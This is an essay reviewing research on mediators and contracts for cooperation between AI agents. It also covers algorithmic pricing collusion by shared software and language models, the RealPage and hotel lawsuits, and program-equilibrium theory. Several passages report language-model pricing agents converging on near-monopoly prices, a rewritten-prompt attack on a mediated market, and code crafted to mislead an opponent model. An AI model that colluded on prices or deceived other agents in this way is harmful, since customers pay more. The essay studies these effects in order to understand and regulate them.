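A language model can read a mediator's terms and decide whether to accept them, so it needs no training with that mediator. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first paper to test this. It matched six models with one another in four games in which selfish play hurts everyone, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Without help, all the models defected. The paper then compared four remedies: repeating the game, letting players see a new partner's record, delegation to a mediator, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on their actions.

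Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can, in theory, support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, while repetition became much less effective when partners kept changing. This difference would matter for agents from different developers, which may meet only once. Cooperation also became more common when they simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, so the models that cooperated under these mechanisms were not simply being exploited.

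In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested how well mediation withstands sabotage. Eighteen agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but needed the other two, so they had to barter, and either side could take the other's goods without delivering its own. The agents proposed and voted on rules for what a mediator would do when both parties to a trade delegated to it and when only one did. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 disruptive agents. Mediation held up best of the eight arrangements tested, which included reputation scores, contracts and paying to punish cheaters. Ng and Shen then rewrote the disruptive agents' prompts six times to find a stronger attack. The most effective version lowered the honest agents' welfare by 13.3 percent, but trade recovered.

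Like an escrow service, this mediator can make both sides deliver once both have delegated to it. That is more direct than a threat to defect, and it may explain much of the result. Cooperation harmed no one outside the game in either study, so neither tested whether models would refuse to join a cartel. Ng and Shen's agents also easily designed a mediator for themselves, and pricing agents might do the same.

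### Promises that cost nothing

Some mediators can influence a game just by promising payments, without playing in it or giving advice. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two firms choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. The first firm has a powerful model and prefers free-form language, while the second pays more to process language and prefers a structured format. If the formats differ, the agents cannot work together.

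| | Language | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

It is an equilibrium for both firms to choose the same format, whichever one it is, and their total payoff is then 8. In a third equilibrium, the firms randomise and choose different formats 51 percent of the time, and their total payoff averages 1.83.

Suppose a mediator wants both firms to use language. It promises the first firm a bonus of 8 if it chooses language and the second does not, and makes the second firm the same promise in reverse. The payoffs become:

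| | Language | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| Structured | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Each firm now does better by choosing language, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose it, so no mismatch occurs and the mediator pays nothing. Any bonus above 7 would work, because without one, if the first firm makes a structured choice, the second earns 5 by matching it and −2 by choosing language.

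According to Tennenholtz, a mediator can bring about an outcome in this way at no cost if and only if the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, no player wants to deviate if the others don't, so the mediator needs to promise money only for cases in which somebody else deviates, and those cases never arise. At any other outcome, at least one player wants to deviate even when the others comply, and the mediator has to pay that player not to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it would have to pay each player at least 2 to cooperate, whereas the delegation mediator pays nothing.

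The players must believe the promise, so the mediator needs the money even if it never spends it. It also has to pay if a player makes a mistake. The steering method in the previous section allows for such payments because learners take time to settle, while this method assumes players immediately see which choice is best.

Such promises cannot create a cartel for free in the one-round pricing game, because the monopoly price is not an equilibrium there, but they could when firms choose algorithms for a repeated market. Luo and colleagues found prompts for language models that were in equilibrium with each other and led to profits close to the monopoly level. A platform that earned a commission on sales could in principle steer sellers to such a pair of prompts without ever paying anything. A regulator could steer them to a competitive equilibrium in the same way, if the menu of algorithms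 had one.

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) combines payments with delegation. A player that joins pays a set amount to the other players, or receives one from them, and must then play the action the mediator draws for it. The law enforces both obligations. Courts do not normally enforce price-fixing agreements, so this version would be less useful to a cartel than a mediator that controls the prices itself.

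### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should intervene before the agents interact, when their owners choose which model, prompt and tools to deploy. The owners' choice is a version of the algorithm-choice game, extended from pricing programs to agents of any kind.

The main example is a contract negotiation. Each firm chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In the table below, each row is a choice by the second firm, and each cell lists the first firm's payoff first.

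| Second firm's choice | First firm: expensive | First firm: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In the only equilibrium, both firms choose cheap models and the second firm uses the tool. Each earns 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47.

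In the formulas behind the table, the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the deal, so it wastes 0.67, which is exactly the firms' combined gain from the ban. The second firm uses it anyway because it improves that firm's share of the deal. The ban raises the first firm's payoff by 0.72 but lowers the second's from 3.90 to 3.85. Paying the second firm slightly more than 0.05 to leave the tool out would have the same effect as the ban, and both firms would gain if the first one paid.

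Besides bans, payments and recommendations, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider a platform that influences developers through the information it gives them. Suppose only the platform knows how adventurous users want their agents to be, and every developer wants to match that preference. The platform wants the average agent to match it too, but also wants some variety. It can add random noise to each developer's recommendation, chosen so that the noise cancels out across developers. With two developers, one gets a setting that is slightly too high and the other gets one that is too low by the same amount. Neither knows which one it got, so neither can do better than follow its recommendation.

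### Results from bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their approach to data from GLEE, a collection of economic games played between language models. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and their payoffs are the average results for the chosen pair over many bargaining settings. With no mediator, in the only equilibrium Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a total payoff of about 0.073.

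Madmon and Tennenholtz first restrict both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the new equilibrium, Alice uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bob uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, and total welfare is 11.3 percent higher. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is also allowed, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it, and welfare is lower than with no restriction. They describe the excluded model as outdated, but Gemini 1.5 Pro belongs to the same generation. They also suggest allowing the whole Gemini family and using promised payments to select the better equilibrium.

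In the second scheme, every model stays available. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a chosen distribution, recommends one to each owner, and gives out vouchers if both follow the recommendation. A linear program like the one for ordinary advice, with payments as extra variables, finds the best distribution and the smallest vouchers that make the recommendations worth following. Welfare rises by 29.6 percent, or by about 20 percent if the vouchers, which average about 10 percent of the original welfare, are counted as a cost. Two pairs of models make up 91 percent of the recommendations.

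The models in these results are all several generations old, so the specific recommendations are no longer useful. The calculation also treats each average as the exact payoff, so small errors could change which pair is in equilibrium, and excluding a single model was enough to turn a loss into a gain. Still, the data show that owners who each choose the best model for themselves can get a worse combined result, and this could well be true of newer models too.

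### Objections to mediating agent design

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets for agents will correct themselves, and that a mediator may stifle innovation or provoke unintended responses. They accept that some interactions need no mediator and that intervention can do harm. They reply that researchers should work out which conditions, such as unequal information or bargaining power, justify intervention, and that mediators should be able to explain their decisions. This is reasonable, but most of that work remains to be done. To know that the pricing tool was wasteful, the platform needed to know the tool's cost and its effect on every possible deal. A platform without this information could easily ban a useful tool.

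A mediator can raise the total while making some owners worse off, as the tool ban did. It can also hurt companies outside the game. For example, restricting everyone to Gemini models takes business away from other developers. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose building fairness into the mediator's objective by requiring that nobody loses, penalising large losses, or including the affected companies as players.

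With pricing agents, the mediator's objective should include customers' welfare. A mediator that maximised only the sellers' total payoff would guide them towards algorithms that collude. Giving customers' losses equal weight would lead it to guide sellers away from those algorithms, because high prices in the test market cost customers more than sellers gain. It could do this with a restricted menu of algorithms, the simplest of Madmon and Tennenholtz's methods. If a marketplace admitted only domination-avoiding learners and offered no delegation of the kind described above, long-run prices would stay close to the Nash level, by Nisan and Zerah's theorem. The marketplace would need some way to check which algorithm each seller was actually running.

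## Shared pricing software and shared models

Most of the mediators described so far exist only in theory, but many landlords, hotels and fuel stations already pay an outside company to recommend their prices, and that company often serves their competitors too. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, describes the usual arrangement. Each client pays a fee and shares its data, the company trains a pricing algorithm on the data of all its clients, and each client decides whether to charge the price the algorithm recommends.

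A common supplier can align its clients' prices in three ways:

- It can pool their private data, so that each firm's price reflects what its rivals know.
- It can recommend the prices that earn the most for its clients as a group.
- It can give them all the same decision rule, so that they react alike to the same events even if they share no data.

One product can do all three, but the effects on prices differ.

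### When a common supplier raises prices

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, models a supplier that sells software to two competing firms. A firm that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells $a-bp+dq$ units. The strength of demand, $a$, changes too often for the firms to follow, but the software can track it. In Harrington's numerical example, $b=1$, $d=0.6$, each unit costs 10, and $a$ is equally likely to take any value between 80 and 120. His formulas give these prices:

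| How the firms set prices | Weak demand (80) | Average demand (100) | Strong demand (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracking demand | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Each with software of its own | 64.3 | 78.6 | 92.9 |
| Shared software, bought independently | 53.6 | 78.6 | 103.6 |
| Shared software, run for joint profit | 105.0 | 130.0 | 155.0 |

In the second row, each firm only learns more about demand from the pooled data. Prices vary, but their average stays at the Nash price of the market without software.

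The third row is more surprising because the supplier does not build in a markup and collect part of the gain through its fee. A firm will pay no more than the extra profit it earns by using the software instead of declining it. If the software set the prices in the last row, a firm that used it alongside its rival would earn about 5,840 on average. A firm that declined it and charged a flat 94 would undercut its rival and earn about 7,060, so nobody would buy the software. With the prices in the third row, a user earns 4,785 and a firm that declines earns 4,702, so the supplier can charge up to 83.

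A firm without the software can't adjust its price to changes in demand, so its profit depends only on its rival's average price. The supplier can therefore keep the average price unchanged and make prices respond to demand as strongly as a monopolist's would, which makes the software more valuable without making it more profitable to decline. Customers are still worse off because, although they buy as much on average as before, prices are highest when they most want the product.

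If the firms agree to adopt together, declining and undercutting is no longer an option, and the supplier can act as a cartel manager. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, extends the model to many firms, only some of which use the software. With the same numbers, average prices under a joint agreement are:

| Share of firms using the software | Users' average price | Other firms' price |
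|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.8 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| 75% | 107.6 | 85.6 |
| 100% | 130.0 | none left |

If the firms decide independently, both groups charge 78.6 on average, regardless of how many firms use the software. Harrington proposes this difference as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Field researchers can also look for it by checking whether users' prices rise as more of their competitors adopt the same product.

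The reassuring result for independent buyers depends on Harrington's assumption that the supplier charges a fixed fee. A supplier that took a share of its clients' profits would want them to charge the monopoly price. Harrington also assumes that the software cannot check whether a rival uses it too. If it could, the supplier could have it set the monopoly price when both firms were clients and the competitive price otherwise. This is the delegation scheme that produced a cartel in a single round. If demand hardly varies, the supplier does best by selling to one firm and committing it to a higher price. With the same values of $b$, $d$, cost and average demand, that firm would charge about 86 and its rival about 81.

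Firms can also ignore a recommendation. In the one-round pricing game, sellers would follow only recommendations that form a correlated equilibrium, and these are all close to the Nash price. A supplier that wants other prices therefore needs a way to enforce them. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models a supplier that can threaten to cut off any client that departs from its prices. The supplier could use this threat to impose a markup, but it earns more by keeping the average price at the competitive level and making prices respond more to demand.

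A software supplier that runs a cartel can adjust the cartel price as demand changes, see every client's actual prices, and punish cheating by withdrawing a service that the client values. Harrington therefore expects such cartels to be more profitable and more stable than those that manufacturers have organised among retailers. He discloses that a defendant in the litigation over hotel pricing software retained him as an expert, although nobody connected with the case paid for or reviewed the research.

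### Firms that share a rule or a language model

Firms can also face less pressure to compete simply because their algorithms make the same mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that each use an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay the full price or needs a discount.

Suppose two firms each use an algorithm to decide whether to charge a customer the full price of 4 or a discounted price of 1, and production costs nothing. Half of the customers would pay either price, and the other half would pay only 1. Each algorithm classifies a customer correctly 80 percent of the time. If the algorithms' errors are independent, 36 percent of the customers who would pay 4 get a discount from at least one firm, and 96 percent of the others can buy. If both firms use the same algorithm, these shares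 fall to 20 percent and 80 percent, because both firms offer each customer the same price.

The firms gain from sharing an algorithm if most customers compare prices. When customers who see two prices they can afford choose the lower one nine times in ten, each firm earns 0.99 per customer with separate algorithms and 1.05 with a shared one. A shared algorithm that was right only 75 percent of the time would still earn each firm 1.00. Jo and colleagues prove that firms sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because it agrees more with a rival's. They also prove that greater correlation between the algorithms always leaves customers worse off, as long as both firms keep following them. The firms need not communicate, pool data or change prices in response to one another.

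Firms that use the same language model share some tendencies but not a complete pricing rule, so they only partly resemble firms that share pricing software. Jo and colleagues include similar pretrained models among the shared components that can correlate firms' predictions. Cahyono cites earlier work in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often than other models when they could not communicate. But a specialist supplier's pricing algorithm turns the same inputs into the same price, whereas each user of a language model writes its own prompt and supplies its own costs and sales history. Fish and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a prompt could move prices substantially.

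The other two routes to higher prices are also less likely with a general-purpose model. A developer that charges for the amount of text processed earns nothing extra when a hotel raises its rates. It would pool private data only if it trained on its clients' records or passed one client's records to another. A company that built a pricing product on top of the model could easily do both, which would put it in the same position as Harrington's supplier.

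Sharing a model also mattered less in market experiments than one might expect. Lee's mixed-model markets were on the whole about as collusive as the same-model ones, and Keppo and colleagues found that sellers using models of different sizes still colluded. Requiring competitors to buy their models from different developers might therefore do little to protect customers from collusion.

### Fuel stations and online sellers

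Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German fuel stations, where a2i Systems and other companies had begun to supply pricing software. Because nobody published a list of the stations that used it, the researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals.

Local monopolies that adopted the software did not raise their prices. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted it, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), but did not rise when only one adopted it. In markets with three stations, margins rose only when all three adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because monopolies should also have gained if it had only helped stations understand their customers.

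Stations choose when to adopt, though, and may do so when they expect margins to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely the rest of its brand had adopted, which helps unless something else changed across the whole brand at the same time. A change in pricing behaviour also does not show who supplied the software. Two stations could have used the same rule, or different programs that learned to react to each other, so the study is better evidence about pricing software in general than about common suppliers.

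Online sellers often use simpler programs called repricers, which set prices by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online retailers of allergy medicines and inferred each retailer's pricing technology from how often its prices changed. Leon Musolff used records of repricing on Amazon. Both studies found that such programs can raise prices, according to the review of evidence in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026).

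A seller gains little by cutting its price if it knows that a faster rival will immediately undercut it, whether or not the two get their software from the same supplier. On Amazon, some repricers also raise their prices at regular intervals, giving rivals a chance to follow. A retailer that updates its prices often may differ from a slower one in other ways, such as its costs, so comparing their prices alone does not isolate the effect of the software.

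### Apartment rents

Calder-Wang and Kim's study covers American apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They worked out which management companies used pricing software, and when, from archived industry surveys, press releases and the companies' social media profiles. They then matched this to each building's rents and occupancy. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings had adopted the software. Nearly all of these used either RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which belonged to Rainmaker until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

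Some of the effects were good for tenants. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and filled more apartments than comparable buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and filled fewer. The higher rents could have come from either coordination or quicker responses to demand, but coordination would not lower rents in a recession, so the software evidently helped landlords follow the market.

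Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas better information about demand should have moved the two in the same direction. The number of buildings using the other product had no significant effect, so a general neighbourhood trend is a less likely explanation. The rise in users' rents also matches Harrington's prediction for coordinated adoption, although a local increase in costs could produce the same pattern.

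They estimated tenants' demand in ten cities, then calculated the markups landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit and the markups they would choose if all users of the same product maximised their joint profit. Before the 2017 acquisition, the joint-profit assumption fitted the data better for both products. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. The comparison was inconclusive for the merged company, possibly because RealPage kept the two systems separate.

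Such a test shows only which of two models fits better, and a third might fit better still. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) raise one alternative in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, which is that pooled information can change rents even if every landlord competes. Their preliminary paper gives a method for distinguishing rents that some information structure could explain from rents that would require landlords to punish one another. Calder-Wang and Kim take no position on whether the landlords broke the law, and did not have access to the algorithms.

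They estimate an extra markup of $25 per apartment per month in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports it as $70 a month in affected buildings and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million apartments, so the two estimates differ mainly in the increase per apartment.

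An article in PYMNTS, a trade publication, gives a reason to expect coordination between landlords to have a small effect. A landlord whose building is nearly full has few apartments to offer tenants who leave a more expensive rival. That landlord is already a weak competitor, so coordinating with it adds little to the rival's profit.

### Batteries that share bidding software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which store power and sell it when it is scarce. Researchers can observe the bidding algorithms' decisions directly because the market's data include each battery's bids for every five-minute interval. Eschenbaum identified by hand which company supplied each battery's bidding software. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two thirds of the battery capacity for which the software supplier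 is known.

His test looks for sales that a battery could have made but didn't. He first estimated how much its stored energy would be worth if kept for later. He then took capacity that had been offered only above the market price, lowered the offer to the market price, and recalculated which power sources would have sold and at what price. If the change would have raised the owner's profit, the owner's interest alone cannot explain the higher offer.

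In the evening peak, batteries often withheld power when selling it would have reduced the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software. Eschenbaum estimates how much weight the bids gave to those profits, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the owner's own profit. The estimate was close to 1, but only where the software supplier controlled about 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity near the market price. He found no effect below 30 percent. Above 70 percent, there were too few cases to test because one owner usually held most of that capacity.

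He tested several other explanations. To check whether any group of similar batteries would give the same result, he replaced the batteries that shared software with matched ones on different software, and none of 500 replacement groups explained the bids as well. The effect came from bids submitted within 15 minutes of the sale, when forecasts were accurate, so hindsight does not account for it. Hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain it. The cost to consumers was about $5.5 million a year, which is small, but the number of batteries is growing quickly.

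This is the clearest evidence so far that a common supplier can make separately owned firms act as one, but it does not show whether the owners agreed to anything. In Harrington's model, software that firms buy independently also sets prices above the competitive level when demand is strong, as it is during the evening peak. To distinguish that from a cartel, one would need to know whether the same software also set prices below the competitive level when demand was weak.

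The data also show the effect of a shared rule, as bids from the same software moved together more closely after a July 2025 reform made more information public about how much energy the batteries held. The information also helped batteries release energy when power was scarce, so a regulator that withheld it would lose some of that benefit.

### The RealPage cases

Renters began suing RealPage and its landlord clients in October 2022, and the US Department of Justice followed in August 2024. According to the law firm Crowell's summary of the department's complaint, RealPage collected nonpublic data on rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts, much of it in real time. Its software drew this data from landlords' leasing and accounting systems and recommended rents for particular apartments and floor plans. One landlord's data influenced the rents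 recommended to its competitors. The department argues that by using the software on these terms, landlords agreed to align their pricing, even if they never spoke to one another.

In the renters' case, a federal court in Tennessee let the claims go ahead in 2023. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the court found that the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. But the court applied the "rule of reason", which requires plaintiffs to show that the arrangement harmed competition, rather than treating it as ordinary price-fixing, which American law condemns regardless of its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the landlords had joined at different times, had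 not communicated directly, had kept some control over their rents and had no way to enforce the arrangement, and the technology was new.

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. Under the settlement, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026).

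Most of these terms deal with pooled data, the first of the three routes. In Harrington's model, better information does not raise the average price unless the supplier also pursues joint profit, so the rule on redesigning features may matter more to tenants than the rule on the age of training data. Limits on data should still make it harder for a supplier to manage a cartel, because it could no longer use competitors' current leases to coordinate their rents. The terms do not stop competing landlords from using the same algorithm.

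In July 2026 the department proposed stricter terms for Willow Bridge, one of the largest apartment managers in the United States. The terms would bar Willow Bridge from licensing any product that uses other companies' private data to set rents, and its own software could not use such data even for training. Willow Bridge also could not combine data from buildings it manages for different owners.

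In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). Neither these settlements nor the government's establish whether the landlords colluded, because a settlement ends a dispute without a verdict.

### Hotels and the appeal courts

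Two lawsuits over the same hotel pricing software have gone differently. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas hotels claimed that the hotels had conspired by using it. A district court dismissed the case in 2024 because the guests had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential information through the software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then, the guests had dropped the conspiracy claim and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences restrained trade. The court held that buying the same pricing software does not by itself limit how a hotel competes.

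In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels made similar claims, and a district court dismissed those too. But in July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the case. It read the complaint as alleging that the software combined each hotel's private data with its competitors' and used the result to recommend prices. It also pointed to the claim that the hotels had not cut rates when conditions would normally lead them to. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. The plaintiffs still have to prove their factual claims, which a court assumes are true at this stage.

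The Ninth and Third Circuits disagree less than Crowell suggests when it describes a growing split between the appeal courts. The Ninth Circuit was not considering a claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and the Third Circuit still looked for pooled private data. Mondaq's analysis finds a larger difference in attitude. The Third Circuit was openly suspicious of pricing algorithms in general, which could make it easier for other plaintiffs to get past the first stage.

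Harrington objects to treating shared data as evidence of an agreement. A hotel may well give a supplier its records because the supplier sets prices well, whether or not other hotels do the same, and the hotel could hardly reconstruct a competitor's records from the prices it receives. His model also provides little support for the claim about rates, because shared software in the model cuts prices by the same amount when demand weakens, whether hotels buy it independently or by agreement. A failure to cut prices therefore doesn't show whether the hotels agreed. Average rates that rose as more hotels adopted the software would be better evidence of an agreement.

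### State laws

Several states have passed their own laws on pricing software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It covers software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them with an algorithm and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords may not set rents based on these recommendations if they know, or recklessly disregard, what the software does. The law covers historical as well as current data, so it is broader than the federal settlement with RealPage. In the summer of 2026, New Jersey passed a law on algorithmic rent-setting and another on prices based on customer surveillance.

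California's law, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint does not have to rule out that the firms acted independently.

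The California definition does not require the data to be private, so two shops that gave the same language model each other's public prices could be using a common pricing algorithm. But without an agreement or coercion, they would not be breaking this law, even if the model led both to charge more.

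## Checking an opponent's code, policy or training

Two agents can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without a delegation mediator if each can check, before it acts, how the other will respond. How much this helps depends on what they can check, since reading a short program reveals far more than knowing a neural network's test results.

### Programs that read each other's code

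In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of the delegation example (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim), two players that submit CliqueBot earn 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, it faces defection and earns at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit CliqueBot. Both submitting a program that always defects is another equilibrium.

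CliqueBot is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if one copy has an irrelevant comment added to its code, it and the original defect against each other. Developers who work separately would never write identical code by accident, so CliqueBot only helps those who have already agreed on the exact code.

### Proof and simulation

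A more robust program bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used mathematical logic to build programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. Critch extended the idea to programs that can search only a limited number of proofs. One of these, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs up to length $k$ and defects unless one of them proves that its opponent will cooperate.

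Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. Let $S$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If $S$ had a short enough proof, both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate, so $S$ would be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies to DupocBot's search. Since a sound proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

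*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that willingness to cooperate and full knowledge of the other's code still do not guarantee mutual cooperation. It pairs DupocBot with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one defecting. With the payoffs above, it earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0. Developers who made slightly different choices about what to do when a proof search fails could easily produce such a pair.

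These programs are impractical to run as written, because searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues instead worked out the results by proving theorems about the programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it.

Simulation takes less computation, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, two copies of this program always cooperate and finish after about 20 nested runs on average. A program that always defects against it earns 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, whereas cooperating earns 3.

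Language models can substitute for a formal proof by reading an opponent's code and guessing how it will behave, but unlike a proof, this gives no guarantee against code designed to mislead them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs that received each other's code. The models developed ways to parse an opponent's program and adapt to it, and a population that began with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising objectives reached approximate program equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends this approach from payoff tables to a game in which agents move around and gather food.

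### Learning against a transparent opponent

People wrote these programs with a goal already in mind. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) asked whether learning agents would find similar policies. In each round of his Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent either acts without looking at its opponent or predicts the opponent's action and responds to it. It learns how often to look and how to respond. To keep agents from predicting each other endlessly, each must act without looking at least once in 1,000 times.

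Ordinary learners ended up defecting even though they could predict each other perfectly. They treat the opponent's policy as fixed, and against any fixed set of predictions that does not reward cooperation, defection pays more. Hutter then used LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), in which each agent expects its opponent to learn too. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of the two policies and $V_A$ and $V_B$ the expected payoffs, agent A changes its parameters in the direction

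$$\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A\big(\theta_A,\;\theta_B+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B(\theta_A,\theta_B)\big).$$

The second argument is B's policy after B takes a learning step of size $\eta$. That step depends on what A does, so A prefers changes that make it profitable for B to cooperate.

When $\eta$ was much smaller than the step the opponent actually took, LOLA agents defected like ordinary learners. When $\eta$ was about three times that step, they almost always cooperated, and their policies were close to Oesterheld's simulating program. Ordinary learners that started close to that program began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. If the opponent copies the action it predicts the agent will take, the agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally than by copying in return, because copying occasionally sets off mutual retaliation. But an agent that cooperates unconditionally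 no longer checks its opponent, so the opponent can defect without retaliation.

LOLA was much less helpful in Chicken. Each agent tried to get its opponent to yield, and with a common approximation of the formula and a large $\eta$, both went straight and crashed. Hutter also modelled the developers' choice as an algorithm-choice game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a moderate $\eta$ was close to the best choice against every opponent, and two developers that chose it got nearly the full cooperative payoff of 30. A moderate $\eta$ was also close to the best choice in Chicken, but two developers that chose it averaged about 21 each, compared with the 30 each would have got if both agents had yielded.

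### Cooperating with similar agents

Real agents rarely have complete access to each other. A neural network that took its opponent's weights as input would also have to process something at least as large as itself, which is far from normal network design. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each agent only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are.

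In their example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold $\theta$, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than $\theta$. The observed difference is

$$|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z,$$

where the noise $Z$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each agent gets its own draw. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

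Suppose one player lowers its threshold to $1-x$ to defect more often. The true difference is now $x$, so its own agent cooperates with probability $1-2x$ and the other with probability $1-x$. The first player gains 1 whenever its own agent defects, which adds $2x$ on average, but loses 3 whenever the other agent defects, which subtracts $3x$ on average. Its payoff falls from 3 to $3-x$, so both players are better off keeping their thresholds at 1.

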